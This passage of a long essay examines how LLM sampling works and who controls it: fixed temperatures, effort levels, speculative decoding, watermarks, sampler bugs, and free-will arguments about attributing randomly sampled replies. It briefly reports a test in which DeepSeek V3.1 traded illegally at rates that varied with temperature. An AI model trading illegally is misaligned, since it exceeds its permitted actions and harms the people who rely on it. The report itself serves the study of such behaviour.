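Anthropic's restrictions began with the reasoning mode it introduced in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide for operators who use Claude through Amazon, lists that mode as incompatible with changes to temperature, top-p or top-k. Operators could still choose a temperature if they turned reasoning off. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic let operators set temperature or top-p but not both, a restriction that had previously been common advice.

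Anthropic restricted these settings much further with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. According to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Under the rule on Anthropic's reference page for programmers, all models released after Opus 4.6 reject any top-k but accept a temperature of exactly 1 and a top-p of 0.99 or more, so that some older programs keep working. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells operators to leave all three settings out of their requests.

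Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended a temperature of 1, but the models still accepted other values. About eight months later, Google removed the choice in Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which ignore the three settings. Google says that later generations will return an error, which is less convenient for operators but more informative. An operator whose old program still requests a temperature of 0 from Gemini 3.6 Flash gets ordinary replies and may go on believing that the setting works.

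The same uncertainty can arise with Claude. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one interface, ignores the three settings for Opus 4.7, while Anthropic's own interface returns an error when an operator tries to change them. An operator using OpenRouter may therefore not realize that the developer controls the sampler, while one who sends the same request to Anthropic finds out from the error.

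OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires operators to remove temperature and top-p whenever a model's reasoning effort is set to anything except "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow "none", so operators can still set a temperature for them by turning reasoning off. Operators can't set one for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which don't allow "none". Operators must also stop requesting token probabilities when reasoning is on, so they can't calculate the credences that Keeling and Street discussed, even at the developer's own temperature.

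OpenAI's guide covers GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models but not GPT-6.2 Astra, which probably follows the same rule. Gemini 4 will probably reject sampling settings too, since Google announced the change for all future Gemini models.

### Reasons given and reasons inferred

Only Google's Gemini 3 guide gives a reason. It says that earlier models often benefited from tuning the temperature, but Gemini 3's reasoning is optimised for the default. Google warns that a value below 1 may cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex mathematics and reasoning. This fits the account of training above, but Google doesn't say what temperature it used in training or publish measurements of these effects.

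OpenAI's GPT-6 guide, Anthropic's release notes and migration guide, and Google's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash give no reason for the restrictions they describe. Google's earlier explanation fits OpenAI's restriction quite well, because that restriction disappears when reasoning is off, but it may not explain the others.

The idea that developers fix the temperature to match training fits Anthropic's rule less well. Opus 4.8 reasons only when the operator asks it to, but Anthropic rejects a temperature of 0.3 whether or not reasoning is on. Anthropic may have trained the model at one temperature in both modes, but it may also have wanted fewer combinations of settings to test and support. A poor match with training is also a clearer reason to warn operators about a setting than to ban it, and Google began with a warning.

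Developers may also fix the temperature for safety. In a test by Libert and colleagues, how often DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally depended heavily on its temperature. Fixing the temperature therefore removes one way a deployed model could behave differently from the model the developer tested. But this motive is an inference, and so is the suggestion that developers withhold token probabilities to make their models harder to copy.

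### What operators say they lost

A developer's complaint on Google's forum, *Constructive Feedback About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, lists uses that depended on temperature. Support assistants ran at 0.1 to 0.3 for consistency, and marketing tools at 0.8 to 1.2 for variety. Some companies generated versions of a text at 0.3, 0.7 and 1 and tested which did best. Researchers need to state their settings so that others can repeat a study, and safety researchers want to see how behaviour changes with temperature. The post proposes three to six months' notice of such changes and more control for verified, paying customers.

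The post also wrongly presents Gemini as the only major interface without these controls. It lists Claude Opus 4.8 among the competitors that offer them in full, but Opus 4.8 had rejected them since its launch in May. A temperature of 0 never guaranteed the "perfectly reproducible outputs" that the post calls for when extracting data, as the Feynman test showed. But it did make replies more consistent, and operators have lost that benefit.

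Google's guide suggests system instructions with explicit rules for operators who want more determinism. These can work, but differently from temperature. If the refund assistant gives "Yes" and "No" similar probabilities for an order that is 31 days old, a rule that refunds end after 30 days changes the network's scores and may make "No" nearly certain. Unlike a lower temperature, the rule doesn't help with questions it doesn't cover. In a reply to the forum post, a commenter says that a Google developer on social media recommended better prompts, and rejects the idea that prompts and reasoning can replace temperature.

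Operators can recover some consistency without changing the sampler settings by sending the same request several times and taking the majority answer. If the assistant answers "Yes" 88% of the time, the majority answer from five separate requests is "Yes" 98.6% of the time, about as often as a single answer at a temperature of 0.5. This takes five times as many requests and works only for answers that a program can compare. Gemini 3 models also no longer support asking for several candidate replies in one request.

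Some operators dispute that the fixed value is best for them. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a programmer reports that at the recommended temperature of 1 the model rewrote code it hadn't been asked to change, removed logging and introduced bugs, and that it did so less often at 0.3. This is one person's impression, with no error counts. It is compatible with Google's advice, which mainly concerns difficult reasoning, because a sharper distribution may help with small edits even if it doesn't help with hard proofs.

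Another programmer complained about the timing. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, they accepted that the new model was better for programming but wanted a transition period instead of a change on the day of release. They ended the post by asking how to replace a temperature of 0.

### Recommended values for open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models can recommend a temperature but can't enforce it. For R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, DeepSeek recommends 0.6, within a range of 0.5 to 0.7, to avoid endless repetition and incoherent text. The instructions for Qwen3 recommend a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20 when the model reasons, and 0.7 with a top-p of 0.8 when it doesn't. They also warn against greedy decoding during reasoning, because it can lower performance and cause endless repetition. Google's warning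 about Gemini 3 also concerns looping at low temperatures, but Google recommends a different temperature.

The developer can also put recommended values in a file called generation_config, which operators download with the weights. Serving software such as vLLM reads the file and applies its values by default, so an operator who never thinks about temperature will usually run the model at the developer's value. If a request sets its own temperature, such as 0.1 or 3, vLLM uses that instead. An operator can also configure vLLM to ignore the file.

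The default can also depend on the software. If one program reads the file and another starts every model at a temperature of 1, two operators who don't set a temperature in their requests may run the same weights at 0.6 and at 1. Each might reasonably say they use the model "as released".

One developer who replied to the Gemini complaint was moving to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, partly because its provider accepts both temperature and top-p. Providers can offer this control or withdraw it, as Google did, but a developer who runs downloaded weights keeps it.

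### What effort settings control

As developers withdrew the temperature setting, they gave operators more control over how much a model reasons. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the reasoning mode, describes a "thinking budget" that operators could set for each problem and says that turning the mode on doesn't switch to a different model. Anthropic introduced effort levels in November 2025 and began replacing budgets with them in February 2026. With Opus 4.7, it added an "xhigh" level between "high" and "max" for finer control over the trade-off between reasoning and delay.

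Google's Gemini 3 has a thinking level, which limits how deeply the model reasons before it responds. Google describes the levels as relative allowances, not exact token counts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra has six levels, from "none" to "max", and operators using GPT-6 can change the level partway through a conversation.

Temperature changes the odds of each token in a given text, while effort mainly changes how much reasoning the model writes before its answer. Replies can still vary between runs at high effort or be identical at low effort. If an operator wants five different slogans, raising the effort may make them more careful without making them more varied.

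Effort can change an answer's content much more directly than a moderate change in temperature does. At low effort, the refund assistant might read only the 30-day rule and refuse, while at high effort it might also find the exception for faulty goods and approve the refund. The second answer is arguably more considered, in the sense discussed earlier, because the model took more of the relevant reasons into account.

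Developers don't fully explain how effort works inside their commercial models. In GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, the effort level is a line of text in the prompt, and the model was trained to reason more or less in response. The setting therefore changes the logits through the network's input, as any other instruction does. Commercial models may use something similar, but an ordinary instruction doesn't always have the same effect as the effort setting. A line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Claude Fable 5.1 from reasoning first, but in Anthropic's tests it didn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above.

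Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default and Claude Fable 5.2 at high, so an operator who switches between them without setting the effort level also changes how much the model reasons. Until June 2026, OpenRouter's own effort setting had no effect on newer Claude models.

### Who may set a value and what it belongs to

An operator who left Claude Opus 4.6 at its default temperature of 1 and then moved to Opus 4.7 kept the same temperature but lost the ability to change it. If a setting were part of the AI exactly when operators couldn't change it, temperature would have become part of Claude in April 2026, even though neither its value nor the sampling calculation had changed.

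Developers also fix many values that nobody would count as part of an AI. Anthropic limits a reply from Claude Fable 5.2 to 128,000 tokens and keeps the data for 30 days, and an operator can't remove either restriction. Fixing the temperature therefore doesn't make it part of the AI, even though an operator's freedom to change it was a reason to regard it as external.

Developers may have trained the weights by rewarding what the network wrote at one temperature. That is a stronger reason to count the temperature as part of the AI than a rule that requests with other temperatures return an error. But a thing can be adapted to something that isn't part of it, as fish are to water. Someone who counts the temperature as part of the AI has to show that the sampler is more like the fish's gills than like the water, and the rule about errors can't establish that.

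## Speculative decoding, watermarks and faults in token selection

Commercial products have no setting for some changes to token selection. In speculative decoding, a second, smaller model proposes many of the words, but the probability of every reply stays the same. A watermark uses a secret key in place of the random number generator, and the probabilities also stay the same on average. Software faults have accidentally changed the probabilities.

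### A small model that proposes the words

Large models are slow because each run produces only one token, and most of a run goes on moving the weights through the hardware's memory. Scoring several proposed tokens at once takes about as long as producing one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, independently found a way to use this:

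1. A small model writes a few tokens.
2. The large model computes its own probabilities for all those positions in a single run.
3. Working from left to right, the sampler accepts each proposed token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the token's probability under the large model and q its probability under the small one.
4. At the first rejection, the sampler throws away the rest of the proposal. It subtracts q from p for every token, sets negative results to zero, rescales, and draws a replacement from what is left.
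5. If it accepts everything, it draws one extra token from the large model.

Suppose the large model would start its reply to a refund request with "Yes" 70% of the time, but the small model prefers "No":

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Large model (p) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Small model (q) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Proposed and accepted | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Redrawn after a rejection | 0.3 | 0 |
| Final reply | 0.7 | 0.3 |

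The sampler accepts every "Yes" and, because 0.3/0.6 is one half, accepts half of the "No" proposals on average. After a rejection, the replacement is always "Yes", because only "Yes" has probability left over. The same method works for any two distributions. The probability that the small model proposes a given token and the sampler accepts it is min(p, q), and the redraw adds the missing p − min(p, q). Temperature and top-p keep their usual effect because the software applies them to the probabilities before the comparison.

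For translation into German, Leviathan and colleagues paired an 11-billion-parameter model with a 77-million-parameter one. At temperature 1, the acceptance rate was 62%, and the pair produced text 2.6 times as fast. Chen and colleagues paired Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with a 4-billion-parameter one and roughly doubled its speed. Chinchilla solved 47.0% of a set of programming problems with the smaller model and 45.1% without it. Chen and colleagues didn't expect identical texts, since the two methods differ in how they use random numbers and how they round, but the scores are close enough to fit the proof.

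In the refund example, the small model first proposed every "No" that a customer reads. Leviathan and colleagues' pseudocode describes each run's output as one token from the large model and the rest from the small one, so by that description the "No" came from the small model. In their illustration, the large model ran nine times to produce a sentence of 38 tokens, so by the same count the small model wrote about 29 of them.

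Crediting each token to the model that proposed it leads to odd results, though. "Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding" also reports a test in which a table of which word tends to follow which proposed the tokens for a German translation. About 20% of its proposals were still accepted, but few people would say the table wrote a fifth of the translation.

It makes more sense to attribute the words to the large model, because it alone determines how often each reply occurs. If the helper proposed "Yes" 90% of the time instead of 40%, customers would still read "No" 30% of the time. Changing the helper changes only which customers get which answer, as a different random seed would. The helper isn't quite like a seed, since it has processed the customer's question, but it also differs from a speechwriter. A politician who strikes out a speechwriter's line normally disagrees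 with it, while the sampler rejects half of the proposed refusals only to keep the total at 30%, whether or not refusing would be right for that customer.

At temperature 0, the sampler accepts the draft model's proposed token only if it is also the large model's top token. The text is therefore the same as the large model would have written alone, apart from differences caused by rounding.

The attribution depends on the acceptance rule being exact. Leviathan and colleagues also describe a lenient version, which multiplies q by a number below 1 before the comparison so that more proposals pass. A factor of 0.1 raises the speed-up in the translation task from 2.5 to 5 times, but the only limit on the distortion is loose: no token can become more than ten times as likely as the large model would make it. In the refund example, a factor of 0.5 is enough for the sampler to accept every proposal.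 Customers then read "No" 60% of the time, which is the small model's probability for that answer rather than the large model's.

Leviathan and colleagues defend some leniency by arguing that two models trained identically would differ slightly anyway. That is a reasonable defense of small differences, but not of a doubled refusal rate. Researchers are still developing versions that give up exactness, as in *Margins, Not Windows* (2026), and customers would have no obvious way to tell which version a company runs.

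### Random numbers from a secret key

A text watermark is a pattern in word choice that lets someone with the right key check whether a particular company's system probably wrote a text. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2022 proposal, in which the sampler picks tokens using a cryptographic function with a secret key instead of at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the same principle. The key and the few preceding words, rather than a random number, determine the choice between, for example, "overcast" and "grey". Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice.

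A simple way to build a watermark is to use the Gumbel-max method described earlier, which picks the token with the largest z_i / T + g_i, but compute the noise g_i from the key and the preceding tokens instead of drawing it at random. Anyone with the key can later recompute the noise for each token in a text. In text written without the key, this noise averages about 0.58. The average is higher in watermarked text because tokens with high noise are more likely to be picked. If every token were a choice between two equally likely candidates, the average would be about 1.27.

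When one token is almost certain, it is selected regardless of its noise, so the average stays at 0.58 and there is no watermark to detect. Anthropic therefore warns that the watermark is sparser in factual passages and code. For example, "Mathematica" is the only suitable continuation of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

The average distribution stays the same if the computed noise is distributed exactly like random Gumbel noise and is independent of the network's scores. Doubling the noise to strengthen the watermark would have the same effect as doubling the temperature, because z_i / T + 2g_i ranks the tokens in the same order as z_i / (2T) + g_i.

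Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. According to Nature Asia, SynthID-Text has a distorting mode, which gives up a little quality for a more detectable mark, and a non-distorting mode, which preserves quality. Google DeepMind tested it on live traffic in its Gemini chatbot. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that the researchers compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked replies, and that users noticed no difference in quality or usefulness. These ratings measure whether people like the replies, so they wouldn't necessarily reveal that a watermark had changed a particular person's answer.

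It can do that because "unchanged on average" means averaged over many keys or many contexts, while a company may use one key for a long time. Suppose the refund assistant's "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 and the same few tokens always precede its answer. With a fixed key, the noise is then the same for everyone, so 70% of possible keys would give every customer "Yes" and the other 30% would give every customer "No". Picking the key at random doesn't favour either answer, but a developer could keep trying keys until the answer came out as "No", which would take three or four attempts on average. The developer would then have chosen the answer without changing the network, the prompt or the temperature.

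A well-designed system can avoid the repetition, for example by returning to ordinary random numbers when the same few words recur. Anthropic presents the affected choices as low-stakes, like "overcast" or "grey". In the Gumbel version, however, the key affects the choice wherever the probabilities are spread out, which can include choices that matter to a customer, such as between a refund and a refusal.

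### The legal duty to mark text

Anthropic added the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) summarises Article 50 of the Act as requiring providers of systems that generate synthetic text, audio, images or video to mark the output in a machine-readable and detectable form. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older systems. In July, Anthropic signed the accompanying code of practice, which has about 190 other signatories.

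The mark applies well beyond the EU. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the API, the Claude apps, Claude Code and other products, and Claude models that operators use through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, in every country where Anthropic offers them. Anthropic says it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, wondered why a technique that needs no retraining couldn't apply to EU users alone. Somebody replied that when Claude writes a text, Anthropic can't know where it will end up.

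On 3 November Anthropic extended the watermark to three earlier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but text from Sonnet 4.6 might not carry it if the request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Anthropic doesn't explain this exception, but it shows that an operator's control of the sampler can interfere with a developer's legal duty. Newer Claude models reject non-default values, so the conflict can't arise with them. Preventing it could be another reason to fix the settings, though Anthropic hasn't given this reason and had already fixed them for Claude Opus 4.7 in April.

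The watermark identifies the sampler, not the network. Text sampled from the same weights with an ordinary random number generator would be just as characteristic of Claude but carry no mark, and a different network with the same vocabulary would produce marked text if it were sampled with Anthropic's key. So anyone who thinks the AI is only the network has to accept that the evidence for "Claude was involved" comes from a part of the system they don't count as the AI.

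The watermark also depends on who chose the words. A translation by Claude carries it because Claude chooses every word, even when all the ideas are someone else's, while a text that Claude has only proofread may show no watermark. So Anthropic says that the watermark doesn't settle ownership or authorship.

### When the software selects the wrong token

Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT began giving nonsensical replies on 20 February 2024 and that users posted screenshots. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the problem to an "optimization to the user experience". In some graphics processor configurations, the low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic produced incorrect results. OpenAI found the cause within minutes of starting to investigate and reported normal operation about seven and a half hours later. It did not say how many conversations the fault affected.

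Claude had a longer run of trouble in August and September 2025, which Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes to three overlapping bugs:

| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August, with a fix on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| High probability for tokens that didn't belong | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
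| Most probable token sometimes dropped | Haiku 3.5, from late August to early September; probably some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

The 16% figure refers to the routing error, which sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). Only the other two faults involved token selection.

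One fault came from a misconfiguration of Anthropic's servers that run on TPUs, Google's specialised processors. It caused an error during token generation that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The other was in top-k selection. To save time, Anthropic's software found the most probable tokens by an approximate method, and a bug in a compiler (the program that translates code for the processor) made that method return completely wrong results for some batch sizes and configurations. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a different problem. Parts of the software stored probabilities with different precision and could rank different tokens highest, so the most probable token was sometimes dropped at temperature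 0. The workaround also hid the compiler bug. In August 2025, engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the precision problem.

Anthropic then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient. The switch could also slightly change which tokens fell inside the top-p limit, and Anthropic suggested that some users might want to adjust their top-p setting.

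If this bug dropped the refund assistant's most likely action, "look up the order", the other three would share its probability. The chance of escalating would rise from 20% to 56%, and the chance of denying the refund from 1.9% to 5.2%. A shop could get the same replies on purpose by banning "look up" with a logit bias. Neither the network nor the replies would show whether a ban or a bug caused them. The bug counts as a fault only because people intended a different distribution.

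Faults are in principle easier to detect than speculative decoding or watermarking. Nobody can detect exact speculative decoding from any number of replies, and only someone with the key can detect a well-made watermark. A fault changes how often tokens appear, so enough replies will reveal it. In practice, Anthropic's benchmarks missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. User complaints alerted the company, and its public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), thanks users for helping to isolate the bugs.

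### Whether the model said those words

OpenAI first wrote that "the model chose slightly wrong numbers", then gave a more technical explanation that blamed the programs running the model. Anthropic blamed only infrastructure. The difference may be only one of style, but OpenAI's first description attributes the mistake to the model itself.

Anthropic's description of the top-k bug fits the network-only view well, because the network computed its scores and the selection step then dropped the highest-scoring token. The ChatGPT fault is harder to classify because, by OpenAI's account, the error was in the model's own arithmetic. A defender of the network-only view can reply that the network is the computation the weights define, and that the faulty processors carried out a different one. But no real processor carries out the defined computation exactly, as the effect of server load on answers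 at temperature 0 showed. The defender therefore has to say how large an error can be before the output stops being the network's, and the weights don't determine that limit.

The test for forced answers in the section on required formats is more useful here. Its two parts are whether the system would fairly often have expressed the same content without the interference, and whether the answer still depends on the network's scores. Stray Thai characters in an English reply and ChatGPT's gibberish both fail the first part, so there is little reason to treat either as something the model said.

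Replies produced under the top-k bug often look normal. An assistant that escalated a case because the bug had removed "look up" did what it would have done in one conversation out of five anyway, and escalating still scored higher than the other remaining options. The reply is also fluent and relevant, so the customer has no reason to suspect a fault. The gibberish probably misled very few people, but a customer who received a well-written refusal by mistake would most likely have believed it.

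## Whether a randomly chosen output can be attributed to the system

Bugs in token selection are rare, but almost every reply that a company samples above temperature zero depends partly on random numbers. Suppose the refund assistant's "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 and its "No" 0.3, and two customers ask about identical orders. The random draw gives the first customer "Yes" and the second "No", although the network computed the same probabilities both times. The second customer could fairly blame the refusal on bad luck, and it's hard to see how an answer decided by luck could be the assistant's own.

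Many draws only choose between wordings, so they don't raise the worry about luck. That worry applies when the random number selects a claim or an act. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) compares a language model with a speaker called Sita, who freely picks one of many ways to express a belief. Sita's options all express the same proposition, but a model's may not, so above temperature zero it can give inconsistent answers to the same question, with nothing in the context to explain the difference.

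### The rollback argument

The same worry is familiar from the debate about free will. Libertarians, in this debate, are people who think that we have free will and that we couldn't have it if earlier events determined everything we do. They therefore need some choices to be undetermined. In 2000 the philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that an undetermined choice is only a matter of chance. Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020), in *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument*, quote the argument at length. It goes like this:

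1. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth. Nothing determines which she will do, and she tells the truth.
2. God returns the universe to its exact state one minute earlier and lets events go forward again. He does this a thousand times.
3. Alice sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth. As the replays add up, the proportion settles at some value, say one half.
4. Someone who has watched 726 replays will feel sure that the outcome of the 727th is due to chance.
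5. The original choice started from the same state as the replays, so it was due to chance too. This is true even if God never replays anything.

An operator can replay the refund assistant's choice, unlike Alice's, by sending the same request a thousand times with new random numbers. About 700 of the replies will be "Yes", and nothing in the network would help anyone predict the next one.

Some replies to van Inwagen don't work here. In *Free Acts and Chance*, Buchak objects to the third step. The proportion has to settle only if Alice has the same definite probability of lying in each replay, which is what the argument was supposed to show. She might lie once, tell the truth for the next 9 replays, lie for the next 90 and tell the truth for the next 900, and if this pattern continued, the proportion would never settle. A free act may have no definite probability. But a sampler gives every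 token a definite probability, so Buchak's objection doesn't help the refund assistant.

Another reply, from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, is that somebody can have a 0.8 probability of going to the pub and still be the one who settles whether to go. Bernáth and Tőzsér answer that if the same decision were replayed many times, an agent who settled every replay would also settle the proportion that ended at the pub, so the probability would explain nothing. This puzzle doesn't arise for the assistant, because random numbers determine its individual replies and the probabilities explain their proportions, leaving nothing for an agent to settle.

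Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians can't plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody would count as free. A sampled token is an openly randomised outcome. If the refusal is the assistant's own in any sense, the reason can't be merely that sampling could have produced compliance instead.

### Torn decisions and neural dice

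Kane (2009), in *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood*, defends undetermined choices with the example of a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting. She wants both to stop and help and to get to the meeting. Kane imagines two networks of neurons in her brain, one for each motive, each creating noise that the other has to overcome. Which one wins is undetermined, but either way she acts for reasons she already had, does something she was trying to do, and accepts the choice as hers.

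The refund assistant can be in a similar position. If a kettle breaks 31 days after purchase, a 30-day limit counts against a refund and an exception for faulty goods counts in favour. If the network gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.5 each, either reply would have a reason behind it, which the assistant could go on to state.

However, an even split doesn't prove that there are reasons on both sides. A network might also give 0.5 each to heads and tails when asked to call a coin toss. The businesswoman's noise comes from her own wish to do the other thing, whereas the random number generator would produce the same numbers whatever the customer had asked. Kane also rejects the idea that her effort stops at some point and "chance takes over", because the indeterminacy is a feature of the effort itself. In a sampler, chance does take over, because the network finishes its computation before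 the random number picks the token.

Kane calls such choices "self-forming actions" because people become who they are partly by making them. Drawing "No" affects the rest of one conversation but doesn't change the weights, so the next customer with a broken kettle faces the same odds. Libert and colleagues treat a rate near one half as a defect for much the same reason, since the system treats indistinguishable cases in opposite ways. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because its draws do change the weights, and an attempt that happens to succeed becomes more likely in future. But the developer's reward determines which attempts count as successes, so this is closer to being trained than to forming oneself.

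Kane has a simpler example that fits lopsided probabilities better. An assassin's arm might jerk because of undetermined events in his nerves. If he hits the prime minister anyway, he is responsible even though he might have missed, whereas a miss would be mere chance because no part of him wanted to miss. By analogy, a "Yes" with a probability of 98% can be the assistant's answer even though the assistant might not have produced it, and the occasional "No" is more like a slip. The analogy relies on the large assumption that a high probability can stand in for the assassin's intention.

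Bernáth and Tőzsér describe a more general reply, which they attribute to Kane, to the philosopher Alfred Mele in one version of his view, and to several others. On this reply, a decision can be free even if the last step in making it is a random event in the brain, as long as the person's own beliefs, desires and character led to that event in the right way.

Sampling meets part of this condition. The network makes some outputs more likely than others based on the question, and *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) points out that the network's learned logits still shape the odds at high temperatures. But the sampler makes the random choice. Someone who counts the sampler as part of the AI can say that the AI made that choice, while on the network-only view an outside device did. So this reply can't help decide whether the sampler is part of the AI, because its result depends on the answer.

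### Chance before judgement

Another way to make chance harmless is to have it act before the person weighs the considerations. Dennett's 1978 essay *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* offers a model of this kind, and *Extract 10*, a short reading on Dennett, quotes the central passage. When someone faces an important decision, a partly undetermined "consideration-generator" brings considerations to mind. The person rejects some as irrelevant and weighs the rest. If the person is reasonable, those remaining considerations explain the decision.

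At each step of sampling, the network first assigns probabilities to the possible tokens, and then one is picked at random according to those probabilities. Nothing reviews the pick before it goes into the text. If the reply is a single "Yes" or "No", there are no later tokens that could correct it.

When a model reasons in writing, sampling is the last step in producing each token, but a random draw early in the reasoning can shape the conclusion. In the broken kettle example, the sampler might have a 40% chance of picking a word that leads the model to write about the exception for faulty goods. If the model does so, the final "Yes" has a probability of 99%; otherwise, it has a probability of 5%. The overall chance of a refund is then about 43%, which is close to even, but most of the randomness comes from whether the exception comes up, because the final draw hardly matters once the reasoning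 is written.

That is roughly the kind of luck that Dennett's model allows. People also forget exceptions, and we still attribute the decision to them. More reasoning can reduce the luck. If the model has three independent 40% chances to bring up the exception, the exception appears in 78% of replies. Later steps can also correct for a bad early draw, such as one that leads the model into an irrelevant remark about the price of kettles.

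The resemblance to Dennett's model is limited because the later steps are also sampled, so an unlucky token near the end can spoil a good argument. The language model might also use those steps to justify a bad idea instead of rejecting it. Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation in a model's estimates came from differences between pieces of reasoning, which shows that chance early in the reasoning can affect the conclusion. Their finding doesn't show how often the later steps filter out bad material, as Dennett's model requires.

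Some systems follow Dennett's order more closely. *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011) describes an artificial agent that simulates possible actions before it acts, with random variation in the simulations. Drawing several complete answers and then checking them also puts chance first, provided that the check examines their content and doesn't just count matching answers, as a majority vote does.

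### Turing's roulette wheel and the fixed seed

In 1950 Alan Turing described a digital computer with instructions to throw a die, or do something equivalent electronically. He wrote that people sometimes said such a machine had free will, though he wouldn't use the phrase himself. In a 1951 broadcast he said that a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will, and suggested a roulette wheel or a supply of radium as one way to achieve this.

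Turing then said that neither was really necessary, because a machine can look random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. In 1948 he had already suggested using the digits of π. The philosopher Proudfoot takes these remarks as evidence that Turing didn't think randomness produced free will. A machine with a roulette wheel could have acted differently only in that the wheel could have stopped somewhere else. On Proudfoot's reading, Turing thought that whether something has free will depends partly on how people respond to it.

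Turing did think random elements were useful, for instance in searching for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The machine could pick numbers at random and test each one until it reached the answer, 81. As in Dennett's account, options are generated at random and a calculation then selects among them.

Most samplers use a pseudo-random generator, so they resemble Turing's example of π more than his example of radium. Once the request and the seed are fixed, only one reply is possible, apart from rounding differences. Rolling everything back, seed included, would produce the same "No" a thousand times, so van Inwagen's argument no longer strictly applies. But Buchak notes that an act that depends on a coin flip is no more up to the agent than one determined by earlier events. The refusal is still a matter of luck, because the seed has no more connection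 with the merits of the order than a roulette wheel does.

A seed differs from radium because somebody can choose it. Turing proposed giving each machine in an experiment a tape of random 0s and 1s to settle its choices while it learned. He saw that the experimenter could fake ten of the digits, and that about one machine in 1,024 would make the same ten choices by luck. Similarly, an operator could try one seed after another until the assistant refused. The refusal would then be the operator's decision, as with a developer who searched for a convenient watermark key.

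### Attribution, blame and liability

Asking whether the refusal was "the assistant's" can be a question about attribution, blame or liability. Attributing an output to a system means saying that the system produced it in a way that reflects how the system tends to behave. Blaming something means holding that it did wrong and has to answer for it. Holding a company liable means saying that it owes someone compensation or another remedy. One of these claims can be true when another is false. We attribute a wrong reading to a thermometer without blaming it, and a manufacturer can owe money for a faulty product even if nobody there was to blame.

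The free will debate is mainly about blame, and Keshet (2026) applies it to language models in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments and regard its actions as its own. In Keshet's view, language models can do neither, and sampling doesn't change that, because randomness makes an outcome uncertain without giving it an author. Keshet says the same of reasoning models, arguing that they select among alternatives by likelihood, consistency or an outside score without recognising reasons as reasons. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

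Keshet seems right that sampling can't create an author. But the rest of the argument would apply equally to greedy decoding. If a language model did have commitments, a random draw between two answers wouldn't obviously remove them, just as noise in the nerves doesn't excuse the assassin.

Keshet also states that developers don't use sampling in training, but they do in reinforcement learning, which rewards models for right answers. This weakens the description of these models as systems that have only learned statistical patterns in language. Keshet's conclusion could still hold, because a network can be trained to give right answers without regarding them as its own.

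Attributing an output to the system requires much less than blaming the system for it, and a rate is easier to attribute than a single reply. Suppose an assistant answers "No" to three in ten customers who make the same kind of request. The network and its settings determine that rate, while the random number determines which customers are refused. An evaluator who reports the 30% refusal rate has therefore described the system, but a single refusal may only reflect the random draw.

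Researchers disagree about how much of such a rate to attribute to the model alone. *SaGE* (2024) calls moral consistency an intrinsic property of a language model and sampling an extrinsic method. It tested five paraphrases of a question at several temperatures and found that the consistency of the answers didn't depend on temperature. Libert and colleagues evaluate the model, the surrounding software, the sampling policy and the tools as one configuration, partly because changing the temperature alone greatly changed some of their results. The two experiments measure different things. Answers can be equally inconsistent at two temperatures even if a particular act is much more common at one of them.

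### One false statement at two temperatures

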